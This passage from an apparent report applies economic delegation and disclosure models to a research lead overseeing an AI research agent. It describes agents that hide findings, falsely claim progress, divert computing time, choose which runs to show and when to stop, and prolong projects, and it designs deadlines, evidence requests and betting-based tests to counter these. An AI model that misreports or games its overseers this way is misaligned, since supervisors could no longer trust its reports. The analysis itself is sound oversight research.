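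The research lead's agent wants to act early, so this result suggests that commitment should matter to her. It matters little in the running example because silence changes her agent's mind by day 1.57, whereas nothing changes the manager's mind about the size of the field. When good and bad news arrive at the same rate, her agent's belief does not change, just like the manager's, and commitment is worth more.

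The delay also depends on the results being private. *Dynamic delegation of experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies an agent that starts with private information about how promising a line of experiments is, but whose results everyone can see. The agent values successes more than the principal does, so it wants to experiment for longer. The best rule sets a cutoff on beliefs. A pessimistic agent has complete freedom and experiments for longer than the principal would like, while the most optimistic agents are stopped sooner than would be ideal. But the principal can act on a good result immediately, because she knows the agent did not make it up. Grenadier and colleagues point out that she also would not want to depart from this rule later, though she would if the agent preferred to experiment less than she does.

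### The right to stop the agent's research

Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2025), in *Delegation of Learning from Multiple Sources of Information*, show that keeping the right to step in can harm the principal even if she can see every result, because this right can change what the agent chooses to investigate.

Their model easily fits the research lead's case. The method either works or fails, and the team can adopt it or drop it. The agent can split its time between looking for proof that the method works and looking for a fatal flaw. If the method works, a full-time search for proof succeeds at a rate of 1 per unit of time. If the method fails, that search never succeeds, but a full-time search for a flaw succeeds at the same rate. A search for a flaw never succeeds if the method works. Both sides get 1 for the right decision and −1 for the wrong one. The agent also gets a bonus of Δ whenever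 the team adopts the method, and the principal gets the same bonus whenever the team drops it. Nobody can hide or invent results, and the principal can see which search the agent is running but cannot tell it to switch.

The principal chooses between two arrangements. Under complete delegation, the agent does the research and makes the decision, and she cannot interfere. Under flexible delegation, she can end the research at any moment and make the decision herself.

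An agent left alone looks for evidence against whatever it currently believes. If it thinks the method probably works, it looks for a flaw, grows more confident as long as it finds none, and eventually adopts the method without proof. If it thinks the method probably fails, it looks for proof that it works and eventually drops it if it finds none. The principal would follow the same pattern, but her thresholds make her readier to drop the method and slower to adopt it. At some beliefs, she would still look for proof when the agent would look for flaws. Each side leans towards the search that leads to the decision it prefers if nothing turns up.

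The right to stop the research helps the principal when the agent is still looking for proof that a method works after she has given up on it, because she can drop the method at once instead of waiting. She cannot use the right to make the agent do more work. If the agent wants to adopt the method after too short a search for flaws, she can only decide even sooner.

But the agent anticipates that she will cut a search for proof short and drop the method, which makes that search less attractive to it. It therefore looks for flaws at beliefs where it would otherwise have looked for proof, because finding no flaw raises everyone's confidence in the method and keeps her from intervening. She would have preferred the search for proof at those beliefs, so her power to intervene makes the agent's choice worse for her.

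The following numbers are calculated from their formulas for a discount rate of 1 and a small bias, Δ = 0.1. Left alone, the agent looks for proof when its belief that the method works is between 0.24 and 0.47, and for flaws when it is between 0.47 and 0.72. If the principal can stop the research, she drops the method once the belief falls to 0.28, and the agent looks for proof only when the belief is below about 0.40.

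| Starting belief that the method works | Value to the principal if the agent decides | Value if she can stop the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.596 | 0.600 |
| 0.30 | 0.492 | 0.503 |
| 0.35 | 0.427 | 0.436 |
| 0.42 | 0.378 | 0.366 |
| 0.45 | 0.366 | 0.359 |
| 0.50 | 0.352 | 0.352 |

The right to stop helps the principal at low beliefs, hurts her between about 0.40 and 0.47, and makes no difference above that. The effect is at most about 3%, so neither arrangement is a serious mistake in this illustration.

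Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova prove that for each discount rate there is a threshold for the bias Δ above which the right to stop never hurts the principal and sometimes helps her. At a discount rate of 1, the threshold is about 0.24. Above it, she wants to drop the method even at some beliefs at which the agent would be looking for flaws. Her intervention there doesn't affect the agent's choices at higher beliefs, because an unsuccessful search for flaws only pushes the belief up, away from the region where she would step in. So she may do better to leave the agent alone only if its interests are close to hers. The threshold falls as the discount rate rises, which narrows the range of biases for which the right can hurt her.

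If the principal knows her starting belief, she can choose the better arrangement for each question. A team that sets one policy for all its projects has to consider which beliefs it usually starts from. An agent that bears a cost for every hour of research gives up sooner on its own, and above a certain cost the principal never needs to stop it. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova conjecture, but do not prove, that their main result still holds for smaller costs.

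The result applies only to quite impatient parties. The proof requires a discount rate of at least 1, so a payoff must lose at least 63% of its value in the average time a full-time search takes to find proof when the method works. In the running example, the discount rate is only a quarter of the rate at which good news arrives, so the theorem does not cover it. At rates that low, an agent with a small bias would sometimes look for evidence in favour of what it already believes, and a right to stop the agent could have a different effect.

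## Agents that want to prolong the project: deadlines, milestones and payment

So far in this report, the main danger has been an agent that wants to act too soon. An agent can also benefit when the research continues, because it keeps its computing budget for as long as the principal thinks the work is worth funding. It then has a reason to hide that the work has stalled or failed, and sometimes that it has finished.

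Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports, most often about estimates and the status of the work. They ask how a principal should fund a project if she can see when it is finished but must rely on the agent's reports of progress until then.

### A deadline for a single stage

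Green and Taylor start with a project that needs one breakthrough. The agent can spend its computing time on the project, where a breakthrough arrives at rate λ, or divert that time to its own use, which is worth φ a day to the agent. The principal pays *c* a day and gets Π when the project succeeds. The agent does not care about the result, so the principal has to reward it for success. She cannot charge it for failure. Neither side discounts the future.

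Suppose the research lead's agent only has to show that a training method works at full scale. Success is worth 10 to her, computing costs 1 a day, and honest work succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a day, or after two days on average. A diverted day is worth 0.5 to the agent. (These numbers are illustrative, and the results below are calculations from the published models.)

An agent that succeeds gives up the chance to divert the remaining days. If *U* is what it expects from carrying on and *R* is the reward, it works only if

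λ(R − U) ≥ φ.

With *r* days left before a deadline, it could get φ*r* by diverting them all, so the reward has to be at least φ(1/λ + *r*), or 0.5 × (2 + *r*) here. A later deadline makes success more likely but raises the reward for every earlier success. The best deadline is

ln((λΠ − c)/φ)/λ,

which is 2 ln 8, or 4.2 days. The reward starts at 3.1 and falls to 1.0 by the deadline.

The principal ends the project unfinished one time in eight, although another day of work would be just as promising as the first. If she could do the work herself, she would never stop before success. She sets the deadline only to limit what she has to pay the agent.

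### When only the agent can see progress

Now suppose the agent must first get the method to run stably on a small model and then show that it works at full scale. Each stage takes two days of honest work on average. The principal sees the final result, but only the agent knows when it has completed the first stage.

A single deadline for the whole project now works badly. An agent with both stages still to complete has a 9% chance of finishing if one day is left and a 2.6% chance if half a day is left. Halving the time halves what the agent can divert but cuts its chance of success by more than two thirds. With half a day left, the agent does better by working than by diverting only if the reward is above 9.4, which is almost the project's full value. So the agent stops working at some point before the deadline and diverts the remaining time.

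The principal wants to end the project at that point if the first stage is incomplete. But if she asks whether it is complete and cancels when the agent says "no", the agent will say "yes" and divert the remaining time.

In Green and Taylor's solution, the principal guarantees funding up to a soft deadline and needs no report before then. If the project is still unfinished at that point, she asks the agent whether the first stage is complete. If the agent says it is, it gets a short, fixed time to finish, after which the project ends. Otherwise it goes on probation, during which she may cancel the project at random, at a constant rate. If the agent reports completing the first stage while on probation, it gets the same fixed time to finish.

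Write *D* for the time allowed after a report of progress. It follows from

(λD + 2)e^(−λD) = (λΠ − 2c)/(λΠ − c).

In the example the right side is 3/4, so *D* is 3.1 days. The cancellation rate on probation is 1/*D*, or 0.32 a day. The soft deadline *S* that is best for the principal solves

(λS + 1)e^(−λS) = φ(λD + 2)/(λΠ − 2c),

which gives day 2.8.

| Project on day 2.8 | Probability | What follows | Chance of finishing |
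|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 40.7% | The agent has its reward | 100% |
| First stage complete | 34.6% | 3.1 more days | 79% |
| First stage incomplete | 24.7% | Probation | 48% |

Overall, the project succeeds about 80% of the time. The contract is worth 1.63 to the principal and 2.95 to the agent. A principal who could do the work herself would get 6.

The cancellation has to be random because with a fixed extension the agent would again give up as the new date approached. If the chance of cancellation is the same each day, the agent's prospects on probation stay the same, so it keeps working. The principal can draw one random end date in advance and keep it secret instead of drawing lots every day.

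### Why a false report does not pay

Consider an agent that has not completed the first stage by day 2.8. If it claims that it has, it gets 3.1 days. This is so little time for two stages that the agent's best choice is to divert all of it, which is worth 0.5 × 3.1 = 1.56. If it tells the truth, it has a 61% chance of completing the first stage before the principal cancels, which would put it in a position worth 2.56. Telling the truth is therefore also worth 0.61 × 2.56 = 1.56, so the agent gains nothing by lying.

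An agent that has completed the first stage strictly prefers to say so. If it kept quiet for a day, diverted the time and then reported, it would run a 27% risk of cancellation, and its payoff would fall from 2.56 to 2.28.

In Escobar and Zhang's model, an agent that claimed success got the decision it wanted. Here an agent that claims progress gets only a short deadline, and its reward depends on a result that the principal can see. She can learn from an unverified report because she has set terms that are unattractive to an agent that has made no progress.

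The report helps her because she can then give the agent a definite time to finish if it has made progress and put it on probation if it hasn't. If neither side could see when the first stage was complete, her best option would be a single deadline on day 6.3, which would be worth 1.51 to her. In this example, she therefore gains about 8% from having an agent that knows its own progress and reports it.

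Green and Taylor also find that the principal can gain by making the report mildly burdensome, for example by requiring paperwork. Suppose filing the report lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. The agent then gains less from a false report, so the principal can allow an extra 0.4 days after a report without giving it a reason to lie. Her payoff rises to about 1.68 with the soft deadline unchanged. She has to compensate an honest agent for the burden, but only if it files a report, and an agent that finishes before the soft deadline never has to. If the burden is too large, the compensation outweighs the benefit.

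The principal also does better if the first stage is somewhat harder than the second, because the contract gives the agent more time for the first. A principal who can choose how to divide a project therefore has a reason to put difficult work before the milestone.

Probation is hard to enforce because she will want to let the project continue when the date arrives. In the example, a project on probation is still worth 1.07 to her. Green and Taylor assume that she can commit to ending it anyway. With an AI agent, a scheduler that cuts off the computing time on a secret date could enforce that commitment, provided that she can't easily override it. They also assume that the project is sure to succeed if the agent works for long enough. In research, a lack of progress is often a sign that the idea is bad, which would give her a better reason to stop.

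### When the agent proposes the milestones

*Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) lets the agent set the terms, whereas the principal sets them in Green and Taylor's model. Senkov compares the agent to a startup dealing with an investor. The project again has two stages. The principal funds the work at *c* a day and can stop at any time. The agent's payoff is the funding, and nobody pays for results. The principal gets *v* if the project is complete when she stops, provided this happens by a fixed deadline. She can't observe the project's progress herself. At the outset, the agent commits to a rule for what it will disclose and when, and its disclosures are true.

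The agent receives all the funding, so its expected payoff equals the expected value of the finished project minus the principal's payoff. It therefore wants the project to be as likely as possible to be completed and the principal to be barely willing to pay. Telling her that the project is complete saves her money without making completion less likely, but if she learns that the first stage is late, she abandons some projects that would have succeeded. The agent therefore prefers to report only completion, and to do so late.

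In the same project as before, each stage takes two days on average and computing costs 1 a day. With a deadline of three days, the agent has a 44% chance of finishing in time. What it chooses to disclose depends on how much the finished project is worth to the principal.

| Value of the project | What the agent commits to disclose | Expected days of funding | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
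| 10 | Nothing | 3 | 1.42 |
| 6 | Completion, but only from day 2.0 on | 2.65 | 0 |
| 5 | Completion at once, and on day 1.7 whether the first stage is still unfinished | 1.93 | 0 |
| 4 | Nothing would persuade her | 0 | 0 |

When the value is 10, the principal is willing to pay for all three days without hearing anything, so the agent stays silent. If she could see everything, her payoff would be 2.05.

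At a value of 6, she would lose 0.35 by funding the project blindly. If the agent promised to tell her as soon as it finished, she would gain 0.21. The agent keeps that gain for itself by saying nothing until day 2.0. If it finishes on the first day, she pays for another day of idle computing.

At a value of 5, even immediate news of completion leaves her with a loss of 0.23, so the agent has to offer more. It promises to disclose on day 1.7 if it has missed the milestone, which happens 42% of the time, and she then stops. The agent sets this date as late as it can while still getting her to fund the project. She would prefer an earlier one. If *T* is the final deadline and κ = *c*/(λ*v*), her best date is

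T + ln((1 − 2κ)/(1 − κ))/λ.

With κ = 0.4, that is 3 − 2 ln 3, or day 0.8, and it would be worth 0.06 to her.

A research lead normally sets the reporting terms for an AI agent, so she does not have to accept such an offer. Senkov's results are more useful to her for judging a reporting plan the agent has drafted. A plan to report only completion may suit the agent better than it suits her. An interim milestone is a real concession, but the agent offers one only when the project is too weak to get funding otherwise. She should probably ask for an earlier date.

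### When an impatient agent reveals everything

An agent that wants a quick decision can be much more open. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Persuading while Learning*, study a sender that gradually and privately learns whether a product is good. The sender gains when the receiver adopts the product, whatever its quality, and gains more if she adopts it sooner. The receiver adopts once her belief that the product is good reaches a threshold. As in Senkov's model, the sender commits in advance to what it will reveal. Without that commitment, its recommendations would carry no information.

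Suppose the agent's belief moves up or down by 20 percentage points at each step and the principal adopts at 70%. When the belief is at 20% or 40%, the next step can't raise it enough for her to adopt, so the agent loses nothing by telling her its exact belief. At 60%, the next step takes the belief to 80% or 40% with equal probability. If the agent recommended adoption only at 80%, its recommendation would be more convincing than necessary. It can therefore also recommend adoption one time in three when the belief falls to 40%. This raises the probability of a recommendation from one half to two thirds, and a recommendation then leaves the principal's belief at exactly 70%.

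This policy maximizes the chance of adoption at each step. Arieli and colleagues call it greedy, and show that it leads to the same adoptions as telling the principal everything until the belief is one step from the threshold. If the steps land exactly on the threshold, the agent can tell the principal everything at the last step too.

They prove that the greedy policy is optimal when the agent is impatient enough. Let *D* now stand for the largest factor by which one step down can multiply the distance to the threshold. The proof applies if delaying adoption by one step leaves the agent with at most 1/*D* of the value. In the example, a fall from 60% to 40% triples the distance, so a one-step delay would have to destroy at least two thirds of the value. If the agent learns in daily steps, the discount rate of 10% a day in the adoption example destroys only about 10% per step, so the proof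 doesn't apply.

It is not yet known whether a more patient agent that starts out uninformed would also be this open. Arieli and colleagues give a two-period example in which patience changes the policy. The agent gets a signal that is right 75% of the time and then one that is right 80% of the time. The principal starts with a belief of 50% and adopts if her belief reaches 72%. If adoption in the second period is worth no more than about 62% as much to the agent as adoption in the first, the agent pushes for adoption at once and succeeds 53% of the time. If it is worth at least 95.5% as much, the agent says nothing in the first period, because it can persuade her more often once it knows more.

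Impatience therefore makes this agent transparent, whereas it leads Escobar and Zhang's agent to claim success without evidence. The difference arises because this agent has committed to a disclosure rule and can't invent a result.

### Pay that ignores the agent's reports

The principal may still want the agent to report each promising result as soon as it appears. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, shows that immediate reporting can be worth nothing to her. In his model, the agent must exert effort to work on a project that may be good or bad. The principal can see a final success, but the agent may first find proof that the project is good, which only it can see. She can pay the agent for success, for a reported finding or for the passage of time, but no payment can be negative. If payments could be negative, she could sell the project to the agent for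 its full expected value and let it keep the proceeds, and the agent would then make every decision efficiently.

In Li's numerical example, the project has a 75% chance of being good. A period of work costs the agent 1 and has a 50% chance of success if the project is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. A good project also yields a finding 10% of the time. Success is worth 8 to the principal.

If the principal could see findings, she would offer a bonus of 3.68 for success in the first three periods and stop the project if the agent had found nothing by then. After a finding, she would cut the bonus to 2 and let the agent continue until it succeeded. An agent that knows the project is good expects 0.5 × 2 = 1 from each period of work, which just covers its effort. An uninformed agent needs a larger bonus, because after two periods without news its belief that the project is good has dropped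 to 43% and its chance of success to 27%. The bonus must then be 1/0.27, or 3.68.

If only the agent sees the finding, the agent will hide it, because reporting a finding in the first period would only cover its costs. By hiding it, the agent earns 0.5 × 3.68 − 1 = 0.84 in the second period and, if it has not yet succeeded, another 0.84 in the third, for an expected total of 1.26.

To get the finding reported, the principal would have to pay the agent at least what it could earn by hiding the finding. Li proves that the principal can do no better than to post a list of bonuses in advance and ignore reports. In the example, the bonuses are 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 for success in the first three periods, and 2 after that. After the third period, an agent without a finding has a 21% chance of success per period, so it stops because a bonus of 2 is not worth its effort, while an agent with a finding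 continues. The principal wanted work in the first three periods in either case, so she loses nothing by learning about the finding only when the agent continues past the third.

The bonuses rise over time because an agent that makes a finding early can use it to collect the remaining high bonuses. That prospect helps motivate the agent at the start, so a smaller early bonus is enough.

The same list of bonuses would be best even if findings came with hard evidence, because the agent could still hide them. Li compares the arrangement to grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which generally fixes each year's amount in advance and uses annual progress reports to decide whether to continue funding.

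Reports are essential in Green and Taylor's model and useless in Li's because the two agents differ in what they gain from an open project. Li's agent gets nothing from an idle period, so the principal can leave the project open and use a low bonus to separate the agents that should continue from those that should stop. Green and Taylor's agent would divert computing time for as long as the project lasted, so the principal has to close it and needs a report to decide when. For an AI agent, the choice between a fixed schedule and progress reports therefore depends on whether it gains anything from continuing to run.

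Li's result also assumes that findings are conclusive. If a finding only makes it more likely that the project is good, he shows that the posted list is close to the best contract when findings are nearly conclusive, but he has no general answer.

### What could stand in for payment

Senkov's model and that of Arieli and colleagues require an agent that can commit to a disclosure rule, but they do not require payments for results. Software can make that commitment binding for an AI system. A script outside the agent's control could notify the principal when the final test passes, or on a set date if an intermediate test has not passed by then. But if the principal controls the script, she can choose the rule, and she has no reason to choose the one the agent would prefer.

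Green and Taylor's contract and Li's both need a reward for success that the principal can vary by date. A score used in training might serve as this reward, but only if the agent still pursues that score when it does the research.

She could also reward the agent with computing time, since Green and Taylor's agent values it. But the agent in the two-stage example values a day of computing at only half of what it costs her, so giving it its expected reward of 2.95 would cost her 5.9. The project generates only 4.58 for the two of them to share, so she would lose 1.32, and no other choice of dates would make the project worth starting.

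The agent's own interest in the result is a more promising substitute. Green and Taylor assume that the agent has no such interest, but an agent with partly shared interests has some. Suppose it values success at 5, half as much as the principal, and receives no payment. Under the two-stage contract, it would still be honest on day 2.8. If it had not completed the first stage, telling the truth would be worth 2.40 to it, compared with 2.34 for falsely claiming to have finished. If it had completed the stage, it would say so and work for all 3.1 days it was given.

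But this agent would waste time earlier. With only the second stage left, it starts working once 5e^(−0.5*r*) is at least 1, where *r* is the number of days remaining. This happens with about 3.2 days to go. If it completed the first stage on day 1, it would have 4.9 days left and would divert the first 1.7 of them. The principal can't raise the reward for finishing early, so she would have to shorten the deadlines and accept a lower chance of success.

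## Asking for evidence instead of a statement

A research lead who can neither reward her agent nor bind herself can still refuse to act on its word alone. She can announce that she will adopt the new training method only when the agent gives her a successful run that she can reproduce on her own data. An agent that has found nothing has no such run, so it can no longer get the method adopted early by claiming success.

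Suppose conclusive good news always comes with evidence of this kind, and checking it is free. The agent then does best by handing over the evidence as soon as it has it, and the principal adopts the method at once. The table compares this with relying on the agent's statements in the adoption example. Its figures are again illustrative calculations from Escobar and Zhang's model.

| Case | Statements, no commitment | Statements, with commitment | Evidence |
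|---|---|---|---|
| Agent values success at 8 | 0.764 | 0.771 | 0.80 |
| Agent values success at 32 | 0.530 | 0.556 | 0.80 |
| Agent values success at 8, good and bad news equally fast | 0.636 | 0.688 | 0.80 |

With evidence, she gets as much as she would from an honest agent that reported continuously, no matter how biased her own agent is. Commitment added at most 0.05 in these cases, while evidence adds as much as 0.27.

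Evidence works so well here because she never wants to adopt the method without good news, so it doesn't matter to her whether a silent agent is hiding a failure. In other cases she might act without proof, and then she has to decide what to infer from the agent's silence.

### Reading silence

Suppose the agent has measured how much the method improves accuracy, and the improvement is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. The more improvement the principal expects, the more widely she will use the method, and the agent wants her to use it as widely as possible. The agent can show her the measurement or say nothing, but it can't alter the number.

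If she read silence as an average result, 2 points, an agent with 3 or 4 would show its result. Silence would then mean 0, 1 or 2, which average 1, so an agent with 2 would show its result too. That leaves 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so an agent with 1 would do the same. Only an agent with 0 has nothing to gain by showing its result, so she can safely read silence as 0. Economists call this argument unravelling. It implies that she learns every result without having to penalize silence.

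The argument depends on her knowing that the agent has a result. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it has none yet. Silence then usually means that the agent has nothing to show, and an agent with a poor result can pass for one of these. In this example, agents with 0 or 1 stay silent and the rest show their results. After silence, her best estimate is

(0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 1.86 points,

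barely below the 2 points she started with. If the chance of having no result is only 20%, the same agents stay silent, but her estimate falls to 1.08.

Early silence is therefore weak evidence, and a principal who punished it would mostly punish agents that had nothing to hide. Silence is stronger evidence once the agent should almost certainly have a result. She can also check the computing system's log to see whether a trial has finished. If the log shows that it has, but not how it went, the unravelling argument applies in full.

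### Asking again after good news

Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, study an agent that may or may not have evidence to show. Their motivating case is the American waiting list for liver transplants, which ranks patients by a score based on laboratory tests. Transplant centres must renew the score every seven days for the sickest patients and every one, three or twelve months for the others, but they may send updates in between. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez cite a 2021 analysis of the records, which found that centres promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority but waited until the deadline to report changes that lowered it.

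Their model has two periods, and the principal must decide at the end of the second. For the research lead, the periods could be two weeks in which her team keeps changing the models the new method would apply to. Each week, the method either helps or does not. In the illustration below, it has a 70% chance of helping in week 1, and there is an 80% chance that week 2 is the same as week 1. She gets 1 for the right decision in week 2 and 0 for the wrong one. The agent gets 1 if she adopts the method, whether or not it helps, so it is more biased than the agent in the adoption example.

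In either week, the agent can run a test that shows with certainty whether the method helps that week. Each test lowers the principal's payoff by 0.21 and the agent's by 0.175. Without a test, the agent still has a 30% chance of learning the answer, perhaps from an unrelated experiment. The agent can show or withhold any result it has, whether or not the principal requested it. The principal cannot tell whether the agent has run a test it did not report. She commits in advance to when she will request a test and how she will decide after each combination of reports, and she makes no payments.

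With an honest agent, she would request nothing in week 1. The answer could change before she has to decide, and since the date of the decision is fixed, an early answer would not let her act any sooner. In week 2 she should request a test if

k ≤ (1 − π) × (chance of deciding wrongly without it),

where *k* is what the test costs her and π is the chance that the agent learns the answer anyway. If no result turned up in week 1, she thinks the method has a 62% chance of helping in week 2, so the right side is 0.7 × 0.38 = 0.27 and the test is worth requesting. If she saw a result in week 1, good or bad, the right side is only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and she should rely on that result. This plan is worth 0.811 to her.

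A biased agent can exploit the plan by running an unrequested test in week 1. If the method helps, the agent shows the result, she adopts the method without asking for more, and the agent keeps quiet about any bad news that turns up in week 2. If the method does not help, the agent says nothing in week 1. She then requests a test in week 2, but the agent skips it because a 20% chance of a good result is not worth the burden.

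The extra test raises the agent's payoff only from 0.527 to 0.543. The principal now pays for a test every time instead of 70% of the time, and she decides correctly 82% of the time instead of 96%. Her payoff drops to 0.608, slightly less than the 0.62 she would get by adopting the method without consulting the agent.

Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez show that her best response is to request evidence selectively. She still requests nothing in week 1. In week 2 she requests a test unless the agent has shown her a failure, and she adopts the method only if the agent shows her a success from week 2. This is worth 0.796 to her, nearly as much as having an honest agent. Testing early is now worth 0.281 to the agent, against 0.448 for waiting, because an early success no longer gets the method adopted.

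It is fair to ask an agent for more evidence after good news than after bad, because only good news gives it a reason to select what it shows. Unless disclosing a failure lets it avoid a test it would rather not run, the agent has no motive to report a result that would turn its supervisor against the method, so she can accept the failure as final.

Her decision under this policy doesn't depend on the week 1 report. In the illustration, she could get the same 0.796 by announcing that she will adopt the method only if she sees a success from week 2. An agent that already knew of a failure would then choose to skip the test. She can therefore drop the early check-in and just require new evidence when she decides.

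The result holds for intermediate costs. If a test costs each side less than 0.14, the principal should request one in week 2 whatever has happened, and the agent will comply. If a test costs the agent more than about 0.23, the agent no longer gains from running one unrequested, and the principal, whose own cost is 0.21, does best to treat an early success as final. That policy is worth 0.798, so she loses little by choosing the wrong one of the two. The problem disappears if the agent can learn only by testing, because any unrequested result then proves that it ran a test without being asked, and she can respond by refusing to adopt the method.

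The transplant records fit the behaviour the model predicts under a fixed schedule, but they do not show that asking again after good news would work better, since nobody has tried it there. The model also has only two dates and a test that is never wrong.

### Choosing which runs to show and when to stop

Real trials are noisy, so true results can mislead if the agent chooses which ones to show. In the earlier test, which a working method always passes and a useless one passes half the time, a single pass raised the principal's belief that the method works from 50% to about 67%. If the agent can run the test five times in private and show her one pass, a useless method will pass at least once 31 times out of 32, so seeing that pass should raise her belief only to about 51%.

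The agent can also mislead her by choosing when to stop, even if it shows every run. Suppose it compares the new method with the old one on ten fresh tasks, and the new method is no better, so the new method wins each comparison with probability one half. After all ten tasks, the new method has more wins than losses 38% of the time, but it is ahead at some point along the way 75% of the time. An agent that may stop whenever the new method is ahead can therefore present it as the winner about twice as often as one that must run all ten tasks.

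In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) design contracts that let the agent stop an experiment when it likes without rewarding it for luck. In their main example, a drug company pays to start a trial, and a regulator, who knows less about the drug than the company does, decides how widely the company may sell it. They want a contract under which a company with an ineffective drug cannot expect to profit, whatever rule it uses to decide when to stop the trial.

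Their solution measures evidence with an e-process, which is like the running total of someone who bets against the hypothesis that the method has no effect. The bettor starts with 1 and stakes part of the total on the new method in each comparison. The odds are fair if the new method wins half the time, so the bettor can expect to make money only if it wins more often. Formally, an e-process is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when one stops.

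In one version, each comparison multiplies the total by 1 + λ(*x* − 0.5), where *x* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 1, a win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Five wins and one loss, in any order, take it to 3.8.

An agent with a useless method might stop after one task if it wins and otherwise try one more. It then ends with 1.5 half the time, 0.75 a quarter of the time and 0.25 a quarter of the time, and the average is

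0.5 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.

It finishes with more wins than losses half the time and more losses than wins a quarter of the time, but its average total is still the 1 it started with. No other stopping rule can raise that average. Chugg and colleagues prove that if the agent gets a single reward at the end, a contract deters agents with useless methods exactly when the reward divided by the cost of entry is an e-process.

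The principal can also reward the agent along the way. If the method has no effect, the total has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching a level *a*, so a payment of *r* on first reaching that level costs her at most *r*/*a* on average. She can choose any milestones and payments whose *r*/*a* values add up to no more than the entry cost. With an entry cost of 1, she could pay 0.2, 0.4 and 6.4 when the total first reaches 2, 4 and 8. Paying 1.6, 0.4 and 0.8 instead would reward early evidence more and strong evidence much less.

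A research lead who pays her agent nothing can use the same bound to decide whether to adopt a method. If she adopts it only once the total reaches 20, a method with no effect has at most a 5% chance of being adopted, even if she checks the total after every task and no matter when the agent stops. For a method that wins 70% of its comparisons, the total grows fastest with a bet of λ = 0.8 and takes a little under 40 tasks on average to reach 20.

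The guarantee fails if the agent can leave out trials or restart for free. In the contract, every trial counts once the agent has entered, so the agent controls only when the series ends. An agent that could run comparisons in private and submit only the wins would multiply the total by 1.5 each time. If the agent could run ten series in turn, each starting from 1, the chance that at least one reaches 20 can be as high as 40%. The contract requires the agent to pay the entry cost again for each new start. To prevent both problems, the research lead would need her own system to record every comparison from the start and carry the total over when the agent begins again.

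The contract also lets an agent with a good method decide when to finish. Chugg and colleagues consider an agent whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of a single final reward. By their approximation, with the 70% method and λ = 0.8, such an agent would collect its reward once the total reached about 5 if each further task reduced the reward's value by 5%, but would continue to about 3,600 if the reduction were only 1%. The principal may therefore get less evidence than she wanted, or wait much longer than she needed to, even though the agent can't profit from luck.

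### Paying to examine a proposal

Checking evidence takes time, so the principal may not be able to examine everything the agent has produced. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies how much she can recover by examining only part of it. In the model, the agent knows what each of several options is worth to her, but it has its own preferences and may lie. She knows only how likely each value is. She can pay to inspect an option, which reveals its value, or take one unchecked. She makes only one decision, so the model does not address timing.

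Suppose the agent has built 20 variants of the training method. Each has a 5% chance of being worth 10 to the principal and is otherwise worth nothing, and each inspection costs her 1. On her own, she should take one variant unchecked, for an expected value of 0.5, because inspecting costs more than it brings in. She can do better by having the agent search for a good variant. She announces that she will inspect only the one it proposes and accept it only if it is worth 10, so she makes at most one inspection. The chance that at least one variant is worth 10 is 64%, which gives her an expected value of 0.64 × 9, or about 5.8.

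The agent's bias matters more when several variants would be acceptable. Say that, after the cost of inspection, one variant is certainly worth 1 and another is worth 100 with probability 1%. The better of the two is worth 1.99 on average. If she accepts anything worth at least 1, an agent that prefers the safe variant will always propose it. If she holds out for 100, she gets it only one time in a hundred. Either way she averages 1, about half of the possible 1.99. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that, with the right threshold, inspecting a single proposal always secures at least half the average value of the best option net of its inspection cost.

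If inspections are expensive, she may do better by checking nothing and taking the option with the highest expected value. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the better of these two simple plans gives her at least a third of what the best possible plan would, if consulting the agent is free. The guaranteed share rises to a half if every option costs the same to inspect. It falls to a quarter if consulting the agent costs a quarter of the average net value of the best option. No plan can guarantee a fixed share of what she would get if she knew all the values herself.

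The one-third figure is pessimistic, partly because the rule chooses between the two plans by their guaranteed minimums. In the case that Hajiaghayi and colleagues use to show that the rule cannot guarantee more than a third, the rule picks an unchecked option worth 1, when inspecting the agent's proposal would have been worth about 2 and the best plan about 3. A principal who estimated each plan's value instead would have recovered two thirds.

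### When an early inspection is worth its cost

In the adoption example, the principal can believe an unverified claim of success from day 1.57 if the agent values success at 8, and from day 6.2 if it values success at 32. If good news arrives earlier, she can inspect the evidence and adopt the method at once, or wait until she can believe the claim without checking it. The table shows the most an inspection is worth to her, on a scale where a successful adoption is worth 2 and a failed one is worth −1.

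| Claim of success on | Agent values success at 8 | Agent values success at 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Day 1 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Day 3 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Day 6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Inspection is most valuable at the very start, when a statement is least valuable, and its value disappears once the agent would be honest anyway. After that, she needs to inspect only for honest mistakes. The figures assume that the agent does not waste her time with claims that an inspection would refute. It gains nothing from such claims, but the example includes no penalty for making them.

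Inspection can also make a single report worthwhile. When the agent values success at 8, one unverified report is worth less than deciding at once, whatever its date. But if she can inspect a claim of success on day 4, the report is worth having as long as the inspection costs less than about 0.13.

An early request for evidence is much less useful for learning about failures. An agent that would lose from a bad adoption reports failures without being asked for proof, but an agent that gains from any adoption will show her no failures, and in the first days she can't infer failure from its silence. To learn early that the method is failing, she has to order a run herself, choose the data, and have the result sent to her directly.

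## How well the models fit AI research agents

Economists built most models of biased reporting to describe managers, contractors and human experts. These models assume that the agent has stable interests and that the principal knows how those interests differ from hers. Many also assume that she cannot see the agent's work. An AI agent may have no stable interests, and the principal rarely knows its bias, but she can see more of its work than many of the models assume.

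### Whether an agent has interests

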